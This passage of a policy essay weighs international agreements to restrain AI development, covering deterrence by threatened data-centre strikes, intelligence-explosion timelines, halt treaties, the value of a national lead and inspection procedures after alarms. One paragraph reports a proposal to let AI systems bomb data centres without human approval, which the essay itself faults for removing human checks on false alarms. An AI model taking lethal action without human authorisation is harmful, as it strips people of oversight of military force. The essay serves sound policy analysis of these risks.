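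The same critique suggests that a country whose economy depended less on AI could also trigger the threatened destruction to weaken its rival. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that holding data centres hostage invites a first strike or their destruction during a false alarm. He adds that monitoring can reveal a breach but cannot give a state a reason to stay in the deal as technology and relative power change.

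Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* questions whether the response could be fast enough. Plan A holds back software while computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year at the start of the deal would take

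365/5² ≈ 15 days in 2033, and 365/5⁴ ≈ 0.6 days in 2040.

Gan's response window also shrinks as chips accumulate, but it does so over months. By Forethought's figures, even a few days' delay in detection or destruction could be too long.

The injured side might also decide not to carry out the threat. In the scenario, by 2040 the United States has 35 per cent of the world's computing power and China has 20 per cent. Each also stores older chips beyond the other's reach, with the United States holding 80 per cent of them and China 8 per cent. If the United States cheated and both sides then destroyed each other's data centres, China's computing power would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth, and China would suffer enormous economic damage. Forethought therefore thinks the threat would be credible only if both governments remained convinced that an intelligence explosion was intolerably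 dangerous.

One remedy it suggests is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. That would remove hesitation, but also a person's last chance to recognise a false alarm. It would contradict the understanding Bessent described in Shenzhen, that humans should take part in military decisions.

Forethought leans towards instead stopping the growth of computing power first and letting software improve slowly. Less computing power would accumulate, so a collapse would be less sudden. But better software leaks to covert projects more easily than chips do, and it may produce models whose reasoning is harder to read. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer, but notes that governments could more easily add data centres later than persuade owners to destroy them.

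### A halt with limits on research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would stop frontier AI from advancing until developers could continue safely. Its draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires monitoring of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. On the assumptions used earlier, about 320 H100-equivalents could reach the upper limit in 90 days. The treaty covers any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. It also prohibits research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make compliance with the limits harder to verify.

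The draft has more steps between suspicion and force than Plan A does. Inspectors can visit suspicious sites, and except in an emergency, countries should first try measures such as trade restrictions and asset freezes. As a last resort, a member could use cyberattacks or military force to stop a project aimed at superintelligence. These provisions partly answer Hendrycks and colleagues' objection that a voluntary moratorium would fail without verification and the threat of force, but they also bring back the dangers of sabotage based on uncertain evidence.

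The AI Futures Project objects to a lasting halt mainly because treaties end. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of American and Russian limits on long-range nuclear weapons, which lasted for decades until the final treaty expired in 2026. A longer halt also gives covert projects more time. The AI Futures Project would therefore use the period of cooperation to make advanced AI safe, but it accepts that a halt is better if the deal is stable and more capable models would add little to safety. A halt would also avoid the huge growth in computing power that worries Forethought.

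Violations of the limits on research are the hardest to observe. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one critic called for stricter rules, with security clearances for researchers and penalties for spreading new methods. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that such restrictions would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. They would also be hard to enforce across borders, because two researchers can discuss an algorithm without using any chips. A government that suspected such work would have little evidence to support a proportionate response.

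### The case for relying on a lead

Critics of reciprocity can accept all these problems and conclude that a country should protect itself. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments, which could use AI to repress people on an unprecedented scale and to change the balance of power. It calls computing power the most important ingredient of AI development. Anthropic would profit from limits on Chinese competitors, but the argument does not depend on the company's motives.

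The theory of repeated games supports this position. Cooperation fails when detection is slow, the prize for cheating is large or the injured side cannot respond, and all three may be true of AI. A lead protects a country even if it cannot see what its rival is doing. An agreement could also weaken that protection. Forethought worries that Plan A would let China nearly catch up in both chips and algorithms, leaving it much better placed to win a race if the deal collapsed.

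Keeping a lead is hard, however. The Carnegie Endowment calls the American lead in data centres fragile because of limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition. Smuggling weakens export controls. National defences are also easy to penetrate, and Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible that American companies could keep their secrets from another superpower without crippling themselves. They also argue that an American project to monopolise superintelligence would be visible from space and invite attack.

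A lead offers no protection if the leader loses control of its own AI. The United States and China also cannot both stay ahead. China would see an American effort to stay permanently ahead as the bid for dominance that MAIM is supposed to deter.

But a lead can also help an agreement work, because it gives more time to verify compliance. With Gan's main inputs and the earlier formula, doubling the gap between the two countries would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to about 16, while halving the gap would shorten it to about 8. With four more months, Washington could wait for an inspection result instead of restarting at the first warning.

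The leader would lose some of this benefit if it used its advantage to demand better terms. In Gan's model, cooperation ends sooner if the follower expects a smaller share of control. An American lead therefore helps an agreement most if China still expects a roughly equal share of what AI brings.

### Designing an agreement for poor observation

Short rounds make cooperation easier if good evidence arrives every round. A government with a δ of 0.9 over three months has a δ of 0.9⁴, or 0.66, over a year. That is just below the 2/3 that tit-for-tat needs with the standard payoffs, so the same government would cooperate under quarterly reviews and cheat under annual ones. But if quarterly evidence is mostly noise, acting on it could do more harm than waiting.

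Small stakes also help, because cooperation can survive slower detection when there is less to gain by cheating. Governments could keep the stakes small by raising a limit on capability in small steps, or by introducing a treaty in stages, as the 2025 halt proposal suggests. Each side would then see whether the other was complying before risking much. Small steps would not help if one breach could still set off an intelligence explosion within days.

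Obligations should concern things the other side can check. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* predicts that verifiability will largely determine which rules the United States and China negotiate. A ban on discussing algorithms would be far harder to check than a limit on new data centres.

Agreed steps after an alarm may bring the largest gain. Suppose δ is 0.9 and an alarm occurs in 50 per cent of rounds with a breach and 5 per cent of rounds without one. Instead of punishing every alarm, the two sides first carry out an inspection, which confirms 80 per cent of real breaches and wrongly confirms 5 per cent of false alarms. If the errors are independent and the inspection takes place within the round, the rates become

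0.50 × 0.80 = 40 per cent for real breaches, and 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent for false alarms.

Deterrence now needs a detection rate of only about 12 per cent, so 40 per cent is more than enough. Even with permanent punishment, the average value of cooperating rises from 2.38 to 2.96 per round, close to the 3 it would be with no false alarms.

Such a procedure could begin with a request through the incident channel, if the governments extended that channel to suspected breaches. An inspection would follow within a fixed time, and the agreement would treat refusal as a breach. The injured side could then suspend part of its own restraint, in proportion to the breach, until a set date. Gan's main example allows 12 months to respond, which would leave time for all of this before a full restart. In Forethought's scenario for 2033, an intelligence explosion could be over in about two weeks, perhaps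 before the inspectors arrived.
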